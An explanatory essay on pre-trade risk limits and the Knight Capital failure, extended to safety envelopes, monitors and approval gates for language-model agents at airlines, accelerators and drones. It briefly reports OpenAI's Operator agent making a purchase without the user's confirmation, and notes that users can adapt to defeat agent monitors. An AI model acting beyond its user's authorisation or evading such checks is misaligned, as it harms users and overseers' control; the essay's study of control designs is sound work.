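A broker can let customers send orders straight to a stock exchange under the broker's identity. If a customer's program goes wrong, the broker may have to pay for trades that nobody intended. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded to such risks with Rule 15c3-5, set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*. The rule applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for themselves or provide access to others.

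The rule requires checks before an order reaches the market. As set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), the broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit fixed in advance;
- orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

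These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer with a faulty trading program can't raise its own credit limit. The rule lets a broker hand certain legal checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows more about the person behind the trade. The first broker remains responsible for everything.

#### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

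Knight Capital, a US broker whose trading made up about a tenth of the volume in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a software error. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

The error began in a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained code for an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally stopped when a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

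In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old signal for switching on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. From 212 customer orders, it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes.

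Knight had several safeguards, but none of them stopped the orders:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Checks on incoming orders | They came before the router, and the 212 original orders were legitimate |
| A cap on the price of each order | It did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected | No software connected the limit to the sending of orders |
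| A screen that showed the firm's positions | It showed trades only afterwards, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy |
| 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |

The $2 million limit could have kept Knight's unintended positions far smaller. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. If these positions had grown at a steady rate, together they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Orders already on their way to the exchanges would have added to the total, and Knight's position limits did not count those either.

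Even without a financial limit, a check that compared the number of shares leaving the router with the number customers had ordered might have caught the error. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.

Knight's staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which made those servers start Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

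Rule 15c3-5 already required limits by law, but that did not ensure that Knight had them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### Who owns, tests and changes the limits

| | Plant shutdown | Insulin delivery | Market access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the limit? | The plant's operator | The pump's maker, with personal settings chosen by the patient and a healthcare provider | The broker |
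| How do they test it? | Regular proof tests | Tests with lost connections and out-of-range data, plus clinical or simulated trials | Periodic tests and a review at least once a year |
| Who may change it? | The operator, after repeating the relevant safety work | The maker, with FDA clearance for significant changes; the patient, for personal settings | The broker, but not its customer |

In each case, a named person or organisation outside the controlling software is responsible for the limit. ABB, an equipment supplier, says that under IEC 61508 the plant's operator sets the target level and the supplier designs equipment to meet it. The operator then tests the equipment in use and manages any modifications. Medtronic's algorithm for preventing low glucose has no user interface of its own, and FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) says that patients manage all its settings through the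 pump or an app.

A limit needs more than the right owner to be independent. Knight was the broker responsible for the limits and also ran the faulty router, so keeping control of the limits away from customers made no difference. Knight needed a separate check between the router and the exchanges.

Testing existing limits can also fail to reveal that one is missing. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokers' self-regulatory body, treats periodic testing as the basis for a certificate that each broker's chief executive must sign every year. Knight had reviewed its controls, but it mainly listed the ones it had and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The certificate its chief executive signed in March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, because of an unnoticed drafting error. The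 FDA's requirement to trace every hazard to a control is better suited to finding a missing limit because it starts from the hazards, provided that someone has identified them.

Changes to the surrounding system can unintentionally disable a limit. IEC 61508 requires engineers who modify a system to return to the appropriate earlier stage of the safety work, which may mean repeating the hazard analysis. Knight had no such rule when it moved the Power Peg counter in 2005. According to the SEC, a written requirement to retest the old code could have revealed the fault then, seven years before it cost the company $460 million.

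## How far these designs carry over to language-model agents

A pressure limit can protect a reactor because engineers know how much pressure the vessel can withstand and a sensor can measure the pressure inside it. An airline agent has a few limits of this kind, such as a monthly cap on total refunds, but no sensor can measure whether its advice was correct. The table compares the agent with three kinds of machine on the factors that determine whether a safety envelope will work.

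| | Aircraft | Chemical plant | Trading system | Airline agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can engineers define the safe states? | Yes, from height, speed and terrain | Yes, from pressure and temperature | Partly: they can cap orders and positions, but a foolish trade may fit under the cap | Partly: they can code fare rules and refund limits, but not good advice |
| Can they predict an action's consequences? | Yes, for some seconds ahead | Fairly well, for reactions they have studied | Poorly, because other traders react | Well for the database, poorly for the passenger's plans |
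| Does a safe fallback exist? | Yes, but it must keep the aircraft flying | Usually a shutdown | The system can stop sending orders, but existing positions can still lose money | Usually: leave the booking alone and call staff |
| How fast must the check act? | Within about a second | Within seconds or minutes | Within a fraction of a second | Before the tool call runs, and a pause of a second or two does little harm |
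| Is someone trying to defeat it? | Rarely | Sometimes, through the network | Sometimes | Often, because a refund is worth money |
| Can anyone undo an action? | No | Some: a valve can reopen, but escaped gas is gone | Only with a second trade at a new price | Some: staff can restore a seat until someone else buys it |

The agent is easier to protect than an aircraft in two respects: it can wait for a check to finish, and it can usually do nothing without making matters worse. Nowaczyk describes a similar fallback for an agent that diagnoses faults in a safety-critical setting. If data are missing or the evidence conflicts, the agent takes no action, gives a short explanation and hands the case to a person. Because a deadline can pass during the wait, the harness should record when a request arrives, so that a passenger who asks to cancel in the 23rd hour doesn't lose the right to do so because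 staff reply in the 25th.

The trading system is probably the closest match. A broker's credit limit caps what a bad trade can cost, but it doesn't determine whether a trade is wise. The airline's refund limit does the same for refunds.

The first two rows cause the most trouble. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it "non-trivial" to apply the Simplex architecture, with its trusted fallback controller, to language-model agents, because their failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored procedures rather than broken hardware. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose putting Simplex around such models in vehicles and drones. They point out that a monitor can't check every property that matters, because some depend on future events or on facts no sensor supplies, and others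 take too long to compute. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no tests of the design.

The row on attackers also matters more for agents than for most machines, because a passenger who wants a refund, unlike a wet road, can adapt to the monitor. An error rate measured with ordinary passengers is therefore a poor guide to the rate with determined ones.

### Which actions can be undone

A Simplex monitor depends on the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still save the vehicle. For an agent that changes records, the nearest equivalent is the set of actions that someone can still reverse.

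*Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, sorts actions into three kinds. A reversible action, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form, leaves no trace once undone. A compensatable action, such as sending a mistaken notification, has a lasting effect outside the program, but a second action, such as sending a correction, can offset it. Irreversible actions include deleting an archive and completing a payment.

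A reversible action can become permanent while the agent is working. The airline can restore a cancelled seat at no cost for a few minutes, but not after another passenger has bought it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that the existing labels on agents' tools don't state how to reverse an action, who may do so, what it would cost or how long it stays possible. If the airline added those four facts to its tools' labels, a gate could require approval for any action that would soon become permanent.

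Few agents have anything like this yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and state, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works. Most of the difficulty lies outside the agent, because a system can easily restore an earlier version of its own notes but can't recover a payment that way.

### Does safe deployment need three separate layers?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can make an agent safe. Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit three residents before 15:00, bring them water if they need it and not disturb anyone's rest. The robot's plan passes through three layers:

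1. Before the robot observes anything, the user layer compares the plan with the caregiver's request and the home's rules. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on.
2. Once the sensors have reported, the operational layer decides whether current conditions are within the robot's operating domain. It cancels one visit because a clinical procedure is under way in the room.
3. While the robot moves, the functional layer limits the force of its arm and stops it if a resident steps into its path.

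Bensalem and colleagues' argument has one premise for each layer. Whether a plan is permitted must be settled before the robot starts, because physical actions are often irreversible. Whether conditions are suitable can't be known until the sensors have observed them. The safety of the movement depends on a path that doesn't exist until the robot moves. They conclude that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages must either skip one of these checks or perform all three without labelling them as separate stages.

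The premises show that this robot needs checks at three different times, but they give less support to the claim that each check needs its own certified layer. If one component performs all three checks in turn, Bensalem and colleagues count it as three layers with hidden boundaries. Counting this way makes their claim very hard to refute, but the claim then rules out little. Their better reason for separate layers is that an auditor can measure how often each one fails.

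The premises also fit the airline example badly. The first requires checking permission without observing the world, but whether a passenger may cancel depends on when they booked, which the agent has to look up. The third concerns movement over time, but a cancellation is a single database change, so one gate can read the passenger's identity, the fare rule and the booking together when the call is made. A rebooking with several steps is more like the robot's journey because something can go wrong halfway.

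#### What someone would have to measure

Bensalem and colleagues join the layers with probabilistic contracts. Each layer promises that a certain property will hold with a stated probability, provided that the layer before it has kept its own promise. The chance that a whole run is safe is then:

P(safe) = P(plan permitted) × P(conditions suitable, given a permitted plan) × P(movement safe, given both)

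With the paper's illustrative values, that is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857, so about one run in seven would break a promise. If developers know only how often each layer fails overall, they can calculate the minimum share of safe runs by subtracting all the failure rates from 1. With rates of 5%, 10% and 8%, at least 77% of runs are safe.

Failures that coincide do less harm here than they did with the two refund checkers. A single failure in any layer makes a run unsafe, so when several failures fall in the same run, fewer runs are unsafe in total.

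One of the paper's four formulas is wrong. It raises the 77% minimum by adding the chance that each pair of layers fails together, and the paper treats the result as a new minimum. But the sum counts a run as safe when all three layers fail. In the paper's example, the formula gives 83.0%, while the exact figure from the same inputs is 82.6%. The difference is small, but a certificate needs a minimum that is no higher than the true value.

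Developers would also struggle to obtain the probabilities. Each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so standard statistical methods that assume independent observations don't apply to individual steps. Uncertainty in the three estimates accumulates, and developers have to measure everything again when they replace the model. Bensalem and colleagues report no experiments. They acknowledge these problems and describe their formulas as a target for certification that a company couldn't use now.

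An airline could avoid part of the first problem by counting whole conversations, since one passenger's chat seldom affects another's. To show with 95% confidence that a layer fails less than once in 1,000 conversations, it would need about 3,000 consecutive conversations without a failure. A busy airline could manage that, but other industries expect far lower failure rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Ordinary conversations, however many, also wouldn't show how the agent copes with fraudsters, a subject Bensalem and colleagues mostly leave out.

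Their most useful idea still holds despite these objections. For each rule, developers can ask when the information needed to check it first becomes available. The airline knows who the passenger is at login, but it can't know whether the booking is still refundable until the moment of the call, or whether the refund arrived until some time later.

### Agents at particle accelerators

Some large scientific facilities have already connected language-model agents to heavy machinery. One is the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. Any interruption to its beam means at least 30 minutes of lost time and affects dozens of experiments.

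*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that ran an experiment on this machine. A user asked it to open and close a set of adjustable magnets while measuring the size of the beam. The agent looked up the range of positions the magnets had covered in the previous three days, wrote a script to move them within that range, ran it and plotted the results. Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours.

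The agent produces a complete plan before it uses any tool, and other software analyses the code it writes before running it. Code that only reads data runs in a restricted mode, while code that changes a setting needs an operator's approval. In *Osprey*, the framework behind the agent, operators can also edit or reject individual steps of a plan (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025). These safeguards are in use, but the evidence for them is one successful demonstration. Neither paper reports how often the agent proposed something dangerous or how often an operator noticed.

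Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) at the Advanced Photon Source, a similar facility near Chicago, want engineers to treat an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller" (*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*). They recommend putting limits on speed, travel and exposure in the instrument's own control software wherever possible.

One control they built sends an agent's commands through a queue that runs a single operation at a time. During a scan, the agent can still read a motor's position, but the queue rejects any command to move the motor because the scan occupies the only slot. The queue can't detect a person moving the motor by hand or a second program sending commands by another route. It also has no approval step, so unless the harness adds one, the agent's commands would move the hardware without review.

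The accelerator is harder to divide up than the experimental stations, because every station depends on the same beam. Agents on the accelerator mostly read data. Where they are allowed to change a setting, software checks each request against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each one. Nothing yet settles conflicts when two agents try to adjust the same equipment.

The strongest control Du and colleagues describe, a dedicated gateway between the agent's computer and the control system, is still a recommendation. It would let the agent read selected channels and change only a few named ones. Because the gateway would run separately, no change to the agent's code could remove that restriction. This makes it more like a plant's independent shutdown system than the agent's own checks are. The paper gives no failure rates for the controls already in use, and the facility's experience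 so far comes mainly from tasks with narrow limits.

### Conditions that change while the model is writing

A model needs time to write a response, and the world may change before anyone acts on it. *HALO* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes software built to handle this for drones. Suppose an agent returns a notice for the operator, a sensor report, a command to fly a route, and a message confirming the route. If the map changes in the meantime, the command is no longer safe and the confirmation would be false, but the notice and the report are still useful.

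HALO handles each part separately. It removes any part that current data no longer support, along with any part that depends on it. It rechecks every command immediately before sending it and gives it a single-use permit. If HALO blocks a command, the agent can't resend it and has to propose a new one based on current data. The new command goes through all the same checks.

Park and colleagues compared HALO with simpler designs:

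| Design | Valid parts kept (recorded responses) | Outdated commands that reached the flight controller (simulated flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the whole response if any part is outdated | 0 of 248 | 0 of 50 |
| Check once, without a final recheck | 248 of 248 | 50 of 50 |
| HALO | 248 of 248 | 0 of 50 |

They also flew a small real drone ten times. HALO withheld the outdated command every time, continued to send the range report, and accepted a fresh command afterwards. The final check typically took less than 0.05 milliseconds, not counting the time to gather the facts it uses.

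These are among the few measured results for a design of this type on a physical machine. But the researchers created the faults on purpose, so the tests don't measure how often such faults occur in normal flight. HALO also relies on the data it receives and the rules its developers wrote being correct. Its guarantee doesn't cover what the drone does after HALO hands over the command.

The airline agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. While the model spends ten seconds writing a reply, another passenger may buy the last seat on the flight it is offering. The harness should then drop the booking and the sentence confirming it, but it can keep the paragraph about baggage.

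### Judging the action separately from the diagnosis

An agent may understand a problem correctly and still propose the wrong response. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chemical reactor losing its cooling. A model might identify the fault but recommend a step that breaks a procedure or relies on a suspect flow meter. The airline agent would make this kind of mistake if it explained the 24-hour rule correctly and then cancelled a 45-hour-old booking.

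ADMITBench is software for testing industrial advice. The model has to submit its advice as a structured record, which must pass five tests:

1. The record is complete.
2. The evidence is valid and up to date.
3. The model has understood the hazard well enough to justify the action, or has passed the decision to someone else.
4. The plant's procedures and the model's level of authority permit the action.
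5. The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

A record that fails any test gets no score, so a good explanation can't make up for a forbidden action. A model that identifies a fault but turns the wrong valve fails. Authority has three levels: giving advice only, proposing corrections for a person to approve, and acting within fixed bounds. The benchmark also accepts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as correct answers when the evidence is poor, so a model that can't identify a fault may still pass if it calls an engineer.

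Misra and colleagues have released the evaluator and profiles of two simulated settings, a reactor and a distillation column. They have published no results for any model, so ADMITBench has not yet shown how often good diagnoses lead to bad actions. It also works offline, so it wouldn't stop a bad action in a running plant. The fifth test would be the hardest to adapt for the airline, which has no simulator that can predict whether a passenger will miss a wedding.

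### Where the comparison is strong and where it is weak

The older designs carry over best to payments, deletions and commands to machines, because software can compare each action with a recorded limit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A payment service that required its own confirmation would have stopped that purchase, whatever the model's reasoning. The airline could delay deletions as Railway does, so that its database hides a deleted passenger profile at once and erases it a month later. Commands to the magnets at the Advanced Light Source are even easier to check, because each magnet has a smallest and a largest safe gap.

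Advice is much harder to bound. The same paper mentions a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Its answers were only text, so any harm would have come later, when an owner acted on them. The city could not have set a numerical limit, and a checker would have needed to be more accurate about the law than the chatbot was. The city could have restricted the chatbot to quoting approved pages, but that would have made it more like a search engine.

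Research agents can go wrong without breaking any limit. Du and colleagues warn that several agents may repeat an interpretation they all took from one logbook entry. A scientist might mistake this for independent agreement. Software can record where each claim came from, which reveals the common source, but someone still has to judge whether the interpretation is right. For the analysis of X-ray measurements, Du and colleagues want agents to display their assumptions and the remaining errors next to the result so an expert can question them.

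Open-ended coding falls in between. Park and colleagues also tried HALO on a software repository, where the action was merging a change into the main code. HALO could confirm that that exact change had passed the tests, that the reviewer's approval was still current and that nobody had altered the main code since. It couldn't check whether the change did what the user wanted, or whether it introduced a security flaw that no test covered. A company can firmly limit where a coding agent runs and which credentials it holds, but it needs other methods, such as testing and review, to judge the code.
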